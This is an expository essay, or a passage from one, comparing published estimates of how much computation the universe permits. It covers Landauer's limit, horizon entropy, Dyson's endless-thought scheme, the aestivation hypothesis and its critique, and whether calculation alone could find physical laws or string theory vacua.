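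The last step is to divide this energy by the cost of erasing one bit. At today's expansion rate, the horizon temperature would be 2.8 × 10^-30 K, slightly higher than its eventual value, and erasing a bit would take 2.6 × 10^-53 joules. The total is

I ≤ E/(k_B T ln 2) = πΩ_m c⁵/(64 ħGH² ln 2) ≈ 1.35 × 10^120 bits,

where Ω_m is matter's share of the universe's energy density, about 30 percent.

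The second factor of eight appears to include a mistake. Krauss and Starkman let the matter thin out as space expands, but they multiply the thinner density by the volume that the matter occupies today. Some of the matter therefore vanishes from the sum. If none of it vanishes, the fraction that arrives is

3 ∫ x²(1 − 2x)/(1 − x) dx, from x = 0 to x = 1/2,

which is about 1/22. This correction nearly triples the total. The two physicists also estimate that a more realistic history of the expansion would roughly double the energy. Neither change matters much beside the 35 orders of magnitude between their total and Bostrom's.

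Their assumptions about engineering could matter far more:

- The collectors travel at the speed of light and never fail.
- They convert all matter into radiation, including the dark matter that makes up most of it.
- All the radiation that they send home reaches its target.
- The computer at home stores the energy without loss until its surroundings have cooled to the horizon temperature.
- It then makes no errors and erases every bit at exactly Landauer's limit.
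- Dark energy stays constant, and no other civilisation has taken the matter first.

If any of these is false, the total will probably be smaller. But two other assumptions make it smaller than it could be, namely that every operation erases a bit and that all the computing has to benefit a single observer. If each group of galaxies used its own matter and kept its own results, no energy would be lost in transit, and the reachable region could erase 64 times as many bits by Krauss and Starkman's reckoning, or about 9 × 10^121.

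Krauss and Starkman point out that even their total would allow computing power to keep doubling every 18 months, as it has during much of the history of computer chips, for no more than 600 years. Over 600 years, it would double 400 times, growing by a factor of 2.6 × 10^120.

### Computing on the spot

A civilisation could avoid the losses from beaming energy home by building computers where the matter is and sending back only their results. The difficulty is that each computer has a deadline. If it works for too long, the expansion of space will prevent its results from ever getting home. At a distance x, the time between the collectors' arrival and the deadline is

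t = (1/H) ln[(1 − x)/x].

A computer 1.4 billion light years away has 31 billion years, one at 5.6 billion light years has less than 6 billion years, and one at 7 billion light years has no time at all. Krauss and Starkman use the Margolus–Levitin limit to work out how many times the matter at each distance could change state before its deadline. They add up these changes and get about a sixth of the total for the central computer. (The fraction is closer to a ninth if the factor of ln 2 in Landauer's limit is kept in the comparison.)

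The central computer can perform more operations because it can wait. One joule allows at most 2.7 × 10^51 changes of state in 14 billion years, but it allows 3.8 × 10^52 erasures at the horizon temperature. This difference more than makes up for the energy lost in transit to the central computer.

This comparison mixes two kinds of operation. The distant computers' total counts changes of state, which need not use up energy, while the central computer's total counts erasures, which do use it up. If the central computer's total also counted changes of state, it would have no fixed limit, because the computer could keep running for as long as its hardware lasted. So the exact fraction doesn't mean much, but the result still shows that a deadline is a serious handicap.

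If w were below −1, dark energy would become denser over time and the horizon temperature would rise, so a civilisation would do better to compute early than to wait. For w = −1.2, Krauss and Starkman find that computing where the energy is found could be up to 10^10 times as productive as bringing the energy home.

### The ceiling set by the horizon's entropy

The event horizon has an entropy as well as a temperature. Gibbons and Hawking found that it is proportional to the horizon's area A, just as it is for a black hole:

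S = k_B c³A/(4Għ).

In *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024) use recent measurements of the universe's expansion to put the entropy of the cosmic event horizon at 2.99 × 10^122 k_B. *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (2009) gave 2.6 × 10^122 k_B. That is almost twenty orders of magnitude more than the entropy of all the giant black holes inside the horizon, the next largest contributor.

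This entropy limits computing because the second law of thermodynamics seems to apply to horizons. The entropy of the horizon plus the entropy of everything inside it should never fall, although physicists have proved this only for small disturbances of an otherwise empty universe. Eventually, everything that gravity does not hold together will cross the horizon and whatever remains inside will decay, leaving only the horizon's own entropy. A civilisation therefore cannot produce more entropy than the horizon finally holds. Each erasure produces at least k_B ln 2 of entropy, so Gurses concludes that a civilisation inside one horizon can perform at most about 5 × 10^122 irreversible operations.

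Krauss and Starkman's total is about 370 times smaller than this ceiling, and most of the gap has a simple explanation. Suppose a civilisation could turn all the energy inside the horizon into heat at the horizon temperature, including the dark energy. The heat would have an entropy of

E/T = (c⁵/2GH) × (2πk_B/ħH) = πk_B c⁵/(ħGH²),

which is exactly the entropy of the horizon when space expands at the rate H. Krauss and Starkman's civilisation can use only the 30 percent of the energy that is matter, and only 1/64 of that gets home. Multiplying 0.3 by 1/64 gives about 1/200. The remaining factor of a little under two arises mainly because they use today's expansion rate. The final rate will be lower, which gives the horizon a larger entropy.

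The same formula shows that Lloyd's total for the past is close to Krauss and Starkman's total for the future because of when the calculations were made. Krauss and Starkman call the similarity interesting but do not explain it. Lloyd's total is roughly the square of the universe's age in Planck times. The horizon's entropy is about three times the square of 1/H in Planck times, and 1/H is now 14 billion years, almost the same as the universe's age. When the universe was a tenth of its present age, Lloyd's formula would have given a total a hundred times smaller, but the limit on future erasures would have been much the same as it is now.

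The ceiling exists only if dark energy is constant. Profumo and colleagues note that if dark energy decays, there may be no event horizon, or the horizon may grow without limit. The universe might then allow unlimited computing. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) states that if w is below −1, the horizon shrinks to nothing in a finite time. In that case, the universe would allow much less computing than the ceiling.

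### Why the totals differ

The table compares the published totals. Arbital's row assumes that the stars shine for as long as Bostrom's do.

| Estimate | Total | What it counts | Source of energy | Temperature or energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbital | 4 × 10^80 | Steps of molecular machines | Starlight | 10^-16 joules |
| Bostrom | 10^85 | Irreversible operations | Starlight | About 100 K |
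| Lloyd | 10^120 | Every change of state so far | All matter, without using it up | No minimum |
| Krauss and Starkman | 1.35 × 10^120 | Erasures, at one place | Matter beamed home as radiation | Horizon temperature |
| Gurses | 5 × 10^122 | Irreversible operations inside one horizon | Any | No specific temperature |

The estimates by Bostrom and by Krauss and Starkman both amount to dividing an energy by k_B T ln 2. Ćirković and Radujkov (2001), in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, had already used this formula for a civilisation that did not wait for the universe to cool. They calculated that, at the sky's present temperature of 2.73 K, such a civilisation could process 7 × 10^69 bits by turning all the matter in a planetary system with the mass of the Sun into energy. They ignored reversible computing and called their estimate conservative.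 Scaling it up to the 2 × 10^20 Suns' worth of energy that Krauss and Starkman's civilisation collects gives about 10^90 bits. The two papers therefore agree about how much computing a given mass would allow, except that Ćirković and Radujkov assume today's sky temperature and Krauss and Starkman assume the coldest possible one.

To separate the effects of fuel and temperature, we can calculate how many bits each energy supply could erase at each temperature. The last column uses Krauss and Starkman's value for the horizon temperature.

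| Supply of energy | Joules | Erasures at 300 K | Erasures at 2.7 K | Erasures at the horizon temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light from 10^20 stars for 10^18 seconds | 10^64 | 3 × 10^84 | 4 × 10^86 | 4 × 10^116 |
| Fusion of all matter in stars, planets and dense gas | 6 × 10^65 | 2 × 10^86 | 2 × 10^88 | 2 × 10^118 |
| Krauss and Starkman's collected energy | 3.5 × 10^67 | 10^88 | 10^90 | 10^120 |

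Going from starlight to Krauss and Starkman's supply increases the total by about 3.5 orders of magnitude, while going from room temperature to the horizon temperature increases it by 32. The amount of computing the future holds therefore depends less on how many galaxies a civilisation can reach than on whether it can save its fuel until space is extremely cold.

Other doubts about the fuel are also small in comparison. Probes that maintained half the speed of light would reach an eighth of the volume that light could. If Hanson and his co-authors are right about grabby civilisations, ours would hold between 10^5 and 3 × 10^7 galaxies, instead of the 20 billion within reach. That would reduce the total by a factor of about 700 to 200,000. A commenter on *How big is the cosmic endowment* considered the same possibility and suggested dividing Bostrom's total by about 1,000.

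Memory has a separate limit. Ćirković and Radujkov note that a black hole with the mass of the Sun could hold about 10^77 bits. That is more than ten million times the number of bits that the energy in the same mass could erase at today's cosmic background temperature. A civilisation could therefore have room to store far more information than it would ever have the energy to erase.

### How many years of human thought?

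If a civilisation used Bostrom's 10^85 operations to run simulated human brains, the number of years of thought it could simulate would depend on how many operations per second a brain needs. Published estimates vary widely. Scaling up measurements of rat brain tissue gives nearly 10^14. Arbital gets 10^16 by multiplying 100 billion nerve cells by 1,000 connections per cell and 100 operations per second per connection, but doubts that 100 operations per second would be enough to simulate a connection faithfully. Bostrom uses 10^18.

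Physics limits how many irreversible operations a brain can perform. A brain gives off about 20 watts of heat at 310 K, where erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. A simulation might need more than that if it had to copy a lot of chemistry unrelated to thinking, but an efficient machine doing the same job as a brain should not need more.

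| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Brain-years from 10^85 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Rat brain tissue, scaled up | 10^14 | 3 × 10^63 |
| Connections between nerve cells | 10^16 | 3 × 10^61 |
| Bostrom's figure | 10^18 | 3 × 10^59 |
| Heat given off by a brain | 7 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^55 |

The first three rows are probably too generous because they treat a step of arithmetic as a single operation. Gurses counts a calculation with 64-bit numbers as at least 64 bit operations, so a simulation that relied on such calculations would get at most a sixty-fourth as many years. But even the last row allows 5 × 10^55 brain-years. If the 10^11 people born so far lived for thirty years on average, that is more than 10^43 times the 3 × 10^12 brain-years they have had in total.

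Bostrom expresses his result as a number of 100-year lives. *Superintelligence 8*, part of a reading guide to his book, gives it as at least 10^58 simulated human lives. For people with living bodies, he estimated at least 10^35 lives, assuming that a tenth of stars have a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, notes that Bostrom meant these figures as numbers of people who could exist, not as predictions. Almost all estimates of how many people the Earth alone can support are higher than the billion Bostrom assumed per planetary system. Yet Newberry's own estimate of the expected number of future lives is about 10^30, after allowing for the chance that humanity never leaves the Earth or the solar system.

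### Why reversible steps need a separate count

A fixed supply of fuel pays for a fixed number of erasures. The number of reversible steps depends instead on how much energy the computer contains and how long it runs:

N ≤ (2E/πħ) × t.

A perfect reversible computer containing Krauss and Starkman's 3.5 × 10^67 joules could change state 2 × 10^101 times per second. It would pass their total of 1.35 × 10^120 after about 200 billion years. By the time the last stars burned out, 10^14 years from now, it would have performed 7 × 10^122 operations, more than the ceiling of 5 × 10^122. It could do this without breaking any law of physics because the ceiling applies only to irreversible operations, which is why Gurses leaves reversible steps out of his scale.

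There is still a limit on how fast a civilisation could perform such steps. The heaviest uncharged, non-rotating black hole that fits inside the event horizon has a mass of 4.3 × 10^52 kilograms, and Gurses calculates that this much mass could change state at most 2.3 × 10^103 times per second. The total number of steps after any finite time is therefore finite, but it keeps growing as long as the computer lasts.

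Any real computer would make errors, and correcting them requires erasing bits. If one step in 10^15 goes wrong and recording each error takes fifty bits, a computer can perform 2 × 10^13 steps for every bit it erases. With the energy that Krauss and Starkman's civilisation collects, and releasing its heat at 2.7 K, it could perform about 3 × 10^103 steps, compared with 10^90 if every step erased a bit. If only one step in 10^20 went wrong, each record would take about 67 bits and the same energy would allow 2 × 10^108 steps. Nobody knows how rare engineers could make errors, so there is no agreed total for reversible computing.

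## Does waiting for a colder universe buy more computation?

A joule used at the horizon temperature could erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can at the sky's present temperature, which seems like a strong reason to save fuel. Physicists were debating such plans before anyone knew that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The earliest and most ambitious plan was to go on thinking forever.

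### Dyson's endless thought

In *Time without end*, Dyson (1979) considered a universe that expands forever but ever more slowly. Its sky keeps cooling towards absolute zero. He assumed that a mind depends on how a brain is organised, not on what it is made of. If minds needed flesh and liquid water, life would have to stay warm and would end when its fuel ran out.

Dyson then proposed a "biological scaling hypothesis". If someone copies a creature with every internal energy reduced by some factor, and puts the copy in surroundings colder by the same factor, the copy should have the same experiences, slowed down by that factor. A mind copied from 300 K to 3 K would take 100 seconds to have a thought that takes us one second. The idea is plausible because energy determines how fast a system changes in quantum mechanics, but Dyson admitted that no experiment could test it.

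Under this hypothesis, each thought takes energy in proportion to the temperature T. The number of thoughts per second is also proportional to T, so the power needed is proportional to its square:

P = k_B f Q T²,

where f converts temperature into a rate of thinking (one moment of thought per second at 300 K) and Q measures the entropy that each moment produces. Dyson took a person to give off 200 watts, which makes Q about 10^23. The total amount of thought depends on the sum of T over time, and the total energy on the sum of T². If T falls in the right way, the sum of T grows without limit while the sum of T² does not.

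Waste heat complicates this because thinking produces heat at a rate proportional to T², while the electrons in a radiator can give it off at a rate proportional to at most T³. As the temperature T falls, the radiator's limit falls faster, so below some temperature a mind that never stopped thinking would overheat. Dyson's solution was for the creature to think for a while, then hibernate while its radiator gets rid of the built-up heat. If the creature halves its temperature, the same thoughts take half the energy and twice as long. They produce half the heat, but the radiator's maximum rate falls to an eighth, so getting rid of that heat takes four times as long.

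The table shows a schedule of this kind. The creature has the same number of thoughts in every period.

| Period | Temperature | Energy used | Time awake (billion years) | Length of period, with sleep (billion years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 K | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 150 K | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 75 K | 1/4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 37.5 K | 1/8 | 8 | 64 |
| 11 | 0.29 K | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | about 1 million |

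The energy adds up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds 2. The number of periods is unlimited, so the number of thoughts is too. On Dyson's schedule, the temperature falls inversely with the 3/8 power of time, and the amount of thought grows as the fourth root of time. He calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

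He also wanted these beings' memory to keep growing. A digital memory made from a fixed number of atoms eventually fills up, but the angle between two stars could serve as an analog memory, because astronomers could measure it to more digits as the stars moved apart. The number of digits would grow only with the logarithm of time, so an immortal civilisation would add to its permanent memory very slowly.

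### Krauss and Starkman's objections

In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman argued that the scheme would fail even in a universe without dark energy. One of their objections is that the sleepers need an alarm clock, which has to run while they sleep. A clock that obeys the scaling hypothesis has a minimum working temperature, so it uses energy at a steady rate and eventually uses up the stored energy. Any clock made from a limited number of parts will also break sooner or later, and nobody can repair it if they are all asleep.

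Krauss and Starkman also doubted that the sleepers could stay in thermal contact with the sky. The background radiation thins out so fast that a body will absorb only a finite number of its photons, even over infinite time, so thermal contact eventually ends. The body also could not keep cooling as Dyson supposed, because once the wavelength of its heat radiation is much longer than the radiator, the radiator gives off far less heat than his formula allows.

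Their most general objection comes from quantum mechanics. A system of fixed size has a lowest energy level and a gap between that and the next one. Each irreversible thought gives off some energy as heat, so the thinker moves down through a finite number of levels. At the lowest, it can only rearrange the same data forever, which the two physicists would not call life.

In *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001), Dyson answered that they were right if life is digital and he was right if it is analog. He had already described the dispute in those terms in a colloquium abstract, *Life in the Universe*. His example of analog life was the Black Cloud from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, a cloud of dust grains that think by exchanging electromagnetic signals. Such a cloud must expand as it cools, and the expansion adds energy levels faster than the cloud drops through them. The number of quantum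 states open to each grain rises as the 3/2 power of the cloud's size, so a cloud a hundred times as wide gives each grain a thousand times as many states.

This answers the objection about discrete energy levels, if such a creature is possible. Overbye (2002), in *The Universe Might Last Forever, Astronomers Say, but Life Might Not*, reported Krauss's reply that nobody knows whether it could exist. Dyson's answer helps less with the alarm clock, because a cloud with a fixed number of grains has only a limited supply of spare parts.

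### Why a lowest temperature defeats the scheme

Constant dark energy makes most of this argument unnecessary. The temperature in the table can halve about 107 times before it reaches the horizon temperature of 2.2 × 10^-30 K and stops falling. From then on, every period takes the same amount of energy, about 2^-107 of what the first one took. A creature that had saved one unit of energy could last another 2^107, or 1.6 × 10^32, periods, but not forever. It could not live on the horizon's radiation, because keeping a body colder than the radiation takes more energy than the body could gain by absorbing it.

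Freese and Kinney (2002) turned this into a test in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*. Suppose the creature is active for a fraction of the time proportional to its temperature, which falls as t^-p. It can have endless thoughts on finite energy only if p is more than 1/3 and at most 1/2. The sky must also cool faster than the creature, so if the sky's temperature falls as t^-q, q must be greater than p. With constant dark energy, the sky stops cooling and q is zero, so no schedule works. If dark energy thinned out even slightly, with w constant and above −1, the horizon temperature would fall as 1/t and the scheme would pass the test, even if the expansion kept accelerating.

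Quantum computers would not make Dyson's scheme work either. Freese and Kinney allow that they could use exponentially less energy, but an infinite energy requirement divided by a large fixed number is still infinite. According to Overbye, Dyson accepted the gloomy conclusion for a universe that keeps accelerating but still disputed it for one that does not.

### Sleeping until the sky is cold

A civilisation that cannot think forever may still want to think as much as possible. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that it should expand early, secure its fuel, and then aestivate, the zoological term for sleeping through a hot summer. They offered the idea as an explanation for why we see no signs of alien civilisations, since old ones may already own large regions of space and be waiting for the universe to cool.

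The length of the wait follows from the expansion of space. The background radiation cools in proportion as distances grow. It has to fall from 2.725 K to 2.2 × 10^-30 K, a factor of 1.2 × 10^30. The natural logarithm of that number is about 69, so distances must grow by a factor of e (2.718) 69 times. Each such step takes 17.3 billion years, and

69.3 × 17.3 billion years ≈ 1.2 trillion years.

For the universe to cool fully, distances must double a hundred times, which takes 1.2 trillion years at 12 billion years per doubling. Sandberg and colleagues give 1.4 trillion years, but the difference doesn't affect their argument. The smallest stars will still be shining then. They calculate that converting the Earth's mass to energy at the end of the wait would power more computation than burning the whole observable universe today.

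The full factor of 10^30 is much harder to get than this suggests, because a working computer warms itself. If it uses power P and radiates from a sphere of radius r, its temperature settles at

T = [P/(4πσr²) + T_h⁴]^(1/4),

where σ is the constant in the law of heat radiation and T_h is the horizon temperature. Sandberg and colleagues apply this to a civilisation that fills a supercluster, a region some 160 million light years in radius, and turns the supercluster's ordinary matter into about 2 × 10^62 joules. The slower it works, the colder it stays and the more bits it can erase in total.

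| Working temperature | Time taken to use the fuel | Bits erased | Gain over erasing at 2.7 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10^-6 K | 10^33 years | 2.5 × 10^90 | 360,000 |
| 10^-8 K | 6 × 10^44 years | 2 × 10^93 | 270 million |
| Just above the horizon temperature | about 10^130 years | 10^115 | about 10^30 |

For the warmest case, Sandberg and colleagues report 10^80 bits, but their own figures for power and temperature give 2.5 × 10^90. The figure in the last row requires a computer that outlives every black hole and pauses for about 10^17 years after erasing each bit. A civilisation that had to finish within 10^33 years, because its protons might decay, would gain a factor of 360,000. The sky will be cold enough for that in about 220 billion years, and waiting longer would add almost nothing. Sandberg and colleagues think 10^-8 K is more realistic than the horizon temperature, because below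 10^-8 K quantum effects, rather than heat, limit how reliably matter can store a bit.

### Room for entropy

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on ‘The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi’s paradox’*, objected that a civilisation should save negentropy rather than energy. An object's negentropy is the difference between the most entropy it could have at its present energy and the entropy it has now. Bennett had shown that a computer need not lose information, but when it does erase a bit, entropy moves out of its memory and must go somewhere else. One bit of negentropy absorbs one erased bit at any temperature.

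A closed box shows how this works. Suppose that it is perfectly insulated and contains two blocks of metal, one at 400 K and one at 200 K, and that warming either block by one degree takes 1,000 joules. An engine takes heat from the hot block, turns part of it into work, and passes the rest to the cold block. The work drives a machine that erases bits, and the heat from the erasures goes into the cold block too. No energy leaves the box, so both blocks end up at 300 K. Their combined entropy has risen by

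ΔS = 1,000 × [ln(300/400) + ln(300/200)] = 118 joules per kelvin.

Dividing the blocks' entropy increase by k_B ln 2 gives 1.2 × 10^25 bits. If the engine and the eraser are ideal, all of that entropy came from the memory. The calculation doesn't depend on the sky's temperature, so the box could erase as many bits today as in a trillion years. Pushing the blocks together would have raised their entropy by the same amount without erasing anything.

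According to Bennett and colleagues, Sandberg and his co-authors implicitly assumed a different kind of store, one that can supply a great deal of work but cannot take in any entropy. A raised weight is a good approximation. A civilisation with only raised weights has to send all its entropy to the sky. Removing each bit then takes k_B T ln 2 of work, where T is the sky's temperature, so waiting for the sky to cool allows more computation. But the real universe is full of objects at different temperatures, such as hot stars and cold planets, and all of them could take in more entropy than they have.

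In the aestivation paper, Sandberg and colleagues had already written that a civilisation could use other ordered resources to erase information, but that making these would presumably take work unless it found them "naturally untapped". Bennett and colleagues reply, in effect, that it would find them nearly everywhere. They report that Sandberg confirmed in correspondence that their summary of his argument was fair, but this does not mean he accepted their criticism.

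### When waiting would still help

Once both blocks are at 300 K, the box has no room left, and the civilisation can go on only by letting heat out into the colder sky. For a store with heat capacity C at temperature T_R and a sky at temperature T, Bennett and colleagues find that it can erase

N = (C/(k_B ln 2)) × [T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)]

bits before the store is as cold as the sky. The two blocks together have a heat capacity of 2,000 joules per degree, and their prospects depend heavily on when the box is opened.

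| What the civilisation does | Bits erased |
|---|---|
| Uses the difference between the blocks, with the box closed | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Then opens the box to the present sky | 2.2 × 10^28 |
| Or keeps it closed until the sky is at the horizon temperature | 2.9 × 10^58 |

A greedy civilisation that opens the box today can't make up the difference by running an engine between the blocks and the sky as the sky cools. The blocks would never be more than slightly warmer than the sky, and an engine gets almost no work from a slight difference in temperature. If the sky cools in small steps of ΔT, each step yields a number of bits proportional to ΔT², while the number of steps grows only as 1/ΔT. The total is therefore proportional to ΔT and approaches zero as the steps get smaller.

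The formula also shows that erasing bits early doesn't reduce the total the civilisation can erase. If it had left the blocks at 400 K and 200 K until the end, it would have erased exactly 1.2 × 10^25 more bits then, the same number it could have erased at the start. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson compares negentropy to savings with no penalty for early withdrawal.

Bennett and colleagues have therefore removed the reason for a civilisation to stay dormant, and with it most of the appeal of aestivation as an explanation for why we see no sign of aliens. A colder universe is still valuable, because nearly all the erasures in the example come at the end, and they come only if the box keeps its heat for a trillion years. A civilisation that followed this advice would be active now but would store its waste heat instead of radiating it, so astronomers looking for the excess heat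 of large civilisations would have less to find than they expect.

A civilisation could put off the need to wait even after its own stores are all at one temperature. Bennett and colleagues suggest building an empty insulated container and trapping some of the background radiation inside. The trapped radiation would be a new cold object under the civilisation's control, so the civilisation could reverse any use of it. But 2.7 K radiation would have to fill a cube about 250 kilometres on a side to match the heat capacity of one of the metal blocks. On their account, waiting makes sense only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it.

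They add that their model leaves out several features of the real universe, including the growing scarcity of photons and the limits of insulation. These features could undermine their argument as well as the one they criticise.

### Large black holes as cold sinks

Some places are already far colder than the sky. A black hole of mass M has the temperature

T = ħc³/(8πGMk_B),

which is lower the heavier it is. For a hole of a billion solar masses it comes to about 6 × 10^-17 K. Sandberg and colleagues mention such holes in a note as an alternative to the background radiation, and a commenter on Hanson's post asked why nobody would use one as a heat sink. In principle, a joule could erase 4 × 10^16 times as many bits there as under the present sky. The sky will stay warmer than the hole for another 500 to 700 billion years. After that the sky will be the better sink, and it will end up about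 3 × 10^13 times colder than the hole.

Getting heat into the hole quickly enough would be difficult, because the radiator has to be cold for the civilisation to benefit, and cold radiators give off very little heat. A radiator surrounding the hole at a thousandth of a degree above absolute zero could send it at most about 40 million watts, the output of a small power station. At that temperature, each joule would erase 2,700 times as many bits as it can today. If the radiator were nearly as cold as the hole, almost no heat would flow. The civilisation would also have to shield the radiator from the rest of the sky and choose a hole that was not swallowing hot gas.

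A giant black hole would therefore suit a civilisation that wanted to think slowly and efficiently now, but it could not serve one that used a star's entire energy output.

### What waiting costs

Galaxies will keep receding while a civilisation sleeps. After a 1.2-trillion-year wait, it could reach nothing outside the group of galaxies where it had settled, so it must expand before it goes to sleep. It might also try to bring matter home. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that colonists who travelled out at the speed of light and sent back whatever they could might collect 2,700 times the mass of the home supercluster. This is under 8 percent of the mass they could reach, because propulsion would use up the rest. If they couldn't use dark matter and thin gas as fuel, they would bring back about a hundredth as much. Either way, the engines would turn part of the mass of entire galaxies into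 light, which nobody has observed. Sandberg and colleagues therefore infer that any sleepers near us have no interest in anything outside their own region, or may have spread widely without caring whether their settlements stay in contact.

Stars will also keep using up fuel while a civilisation waits. They turn so little of their mass into light that the loss would be trivial for a civilisation that could later use black holes to convert the remaining mass into energy. The loss would be serious for one that relied on fusion, because the hydrogen share of ordinary matter will fall from nearly three quarters to about a fifth over about a trillion years. That civilisation would have to put out its stars or capture their light before it started waiting, and astronomers would notice if it did either.

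A sleeping civilisation would also need machines to guard its fuel from rivals. Sandberg and colleagues expect these machines to stop newcomers from wasting the fuel, for example by forbidding self-copying probes. If we live inside such a territory, we might learn of it only when we tried to launch such probes. The guards might also deter invaders by threatening to destroy the resources the invaders wanted. Hanson thinks defence would require a lot of constant activity, which makes it harder to believe that the sleepers would be invisible.

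He also thinks that, even without enemies, a civilisation that wants to get a lot done with efficient computers should start as soon as it can, because those computers have to run slowly.

The gain from waiting can be weighed directly against the risk of being destroyed first. Over 1.2 trillion years, the number of bits that a joule can erase into the sky grows by a factor of 10^30, but that is only about 6 percent every billion years. The growth stops once the computer's own heat matters more than the sky's. Sandberg and colleagues argue that impatience need not count against waiting, because a sleeper experiences none of it, but the risk of destruction does count. If a civilisation has a 10 percent chance of being destroyed in each billion years, the expected value of its fuel falls every year that it waits. With a 1 percent chance, the expected value rises, although the civilisation has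 only about a 1 in 170,000 chance of surviving the whole 1.2 trillion years.

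## Could calculation alone reveal the laws of nature?

A machine civilisation that survived long enough to use its fuel well might perform 10^120 operations or more. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees (2015) predicted that machines rather than humans will "most fully understand the world", and that their insights may be as far beyond us as string theory is beyond a mouse. When an interviewer asked him what questions such minds would ponder, he answered that we cannot conceive of them (University of Cambridge, *Aliens, very strange universes and Brexit*).

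Rees is more cautious about computation in Prospect's *What are the limits of human understanding*. A machine might calculate the properties of millions of materials and find one that conducts electricity perfectly at room temperature, a discovery that would earn a human scientist a Nobel prize. But he thinks computing something is different from understanding it, and that some mysteries may remain even for our post-human descendants.

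To discover the laws of nature, a mind has to find candidate laws, work out what they imply, and determine which of them is true. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity are both mathematically consistent, so a machine with no observations of the sky could in principle write down both. It could also work out that starlight grazing the Sun should bend by 0.87 seconds of arc if Newton was right and by 1.75 if Einstein was. But it could not determine by further calculation which theory described its universe. Astronomers found out by photographing stars near the Sun during the eclipse of 1919.

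### How far a blind search could go

Suppose a civilisation writes every possible theory as a string of bits and tests the strings one by one, with no idea which are promising. There are 2^n strings of n bits, and 10^120 operations is about 2^399. Even if each test took a single operation, the search could cover only theories shorter than about 400 bits, the length of 50 characters of ordinary text. If each test took 10^20 operations, the limit would fall to 332 bits.

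More computing power hardly helps a blind search, because ten times as many operations extend its reach by only 3.3 bits. Bostrom's 10^85 operations would reach 282 bits, and the ceiling of 5 × 10^122 would reach 408. So the enormous disagreements about how much the universe can compute make little difference to what such a search could find.

A quantum computer could search further, using a method the computer scientist Lov Grover published in 1996. The computer starts with an equal mixture of all N candidates, in which the right one has an amplitude of 1/√N. (The square of a candidate's amplitude is the probability that a measurement will give that candidate.) Each step raises the right candidate's amplitude by about 2/√N, so after roughly √N steps a measurement will almost certainly give the right candidate. With 10^120 steps, the computer could search 10^240 candidates, which is about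 the number of possible theories 800 bits long. Computer scientists have proved that no quantum method can do much better without some information about where to look.

The Standard Model, physicists' best theory of particles and forces, contains at least 19 constants that nobody can derive, so experimenters have to measure them. Writing down 19 constants to about nine decimal digits (30 bits) each takes 570 bits. Describing the masses and mixing of neutrinos takes at least seven more constants.

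| What the search has to find | Bits | Candidates to test one by one | Steps in a quantum search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 constants to three digits | 190 | 2 × 10^57 | 4 × 10^28 |
| 19 constants to nine digits | 570 | 4 × 10^171 | 6 × 10^85 |
| 26 constants to nine digits | 780 | 6 × 10^234 | 3 × 10^117 |

Whether blind search could find the constants depends on how precisely we want them. Physicists know most of them to only a few digits, and 10^120 operations would easily cover every combination at that precision. At nine digits, an ordinary search would fail. A quantum search could cover all 26 constants, but it would have only a few hundred operations to test each combination. Calculating what a set of constants implies for a single particle collision can take many billions of operations. These figures also leave out the bits needed to state the equations that contain the constants.

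Physicists did not need a search of this kind, because they had data. If experiments can isolate each constant, finding 19 constants to nine digits takes 19 separate searches through about a billion values each. A phone could go through those 2 × 10^10 values in about a minute, whereas searching for all the constants together would involve 4 × 10^171 combinations. Knowing the structure of a problem helps in the same way. A computer chip with 309 on-off inputs has more than 10^93 possible combinations of inputs. Bremermann calculated that a computer as large as the Earth could not process that many bits in the Earth's lifetime. Engineers can still test such chips because they know how the parts connect and can check them a few at a time. A cosmic computer would also have to rely mostly on structure and data.

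### String theory's many solutions

Some physicists have hoped that mathematics would allow only one possible theory. String theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, seemed promising because its basic equations contain no adjustable constants. But it requires extra dimensions of space, usually six, which must be curled up too small to see. They can curl up in many ways, and magnetic-like fields called fluxes can thread them in many more. Each stable arrangement, or vacuum, has its own particles, forces and constants. A common estimate is that there are at least 10^500 vacua, and even a quantum search through that many would take about 10^250 steps.

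A clever algorithm might avoid checking every vacuum. In 2006, Denef and Douglas, in *Computational complexity of the landscape I*, asked how hard it would be to find one with the right cosmological constant, the energy of empty space. In the units natural to quantum gravity, its value is only about 10^-120. They used a simplified model in which a vacuum's energy is

Λ = Λ₀ + Σ g_ij N_i N_j,

where Λ₀ is a negative starting value, the whole numbers N_i count the units of each flux, and the constants g_ij set how much energy the fluxes add. We can picture each vacuum as a point on a grid with as many dimensions as there are fluxes. The vacua with almost no energy lie in an extremely thin shell around the centre. With hundreds of dimensions, the shell almost certainly contains some grid points, but this does not tell us where they are.

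Denef and Douglas proved that finding them is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if a quick way of solving it would give a quick way of solving every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no quick way exists, though nobody has proved it.

An even simpler model shows where the difficulty comes from. In this model, a vacuum depends on many fields, each with a high-energy and a low-energy setting, and its total energy is the sum of the fields' energies. Finding a vacuum with a given total energy is then like finding numbers in a list that add up to a target. Checking a proposed answer is easy, but n fields have 2^n combinations of settings. Denef and Douglas calculate that a computer checking a billion combinations a second would need two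 weeks for 50 fields and 10^104 years for 400.

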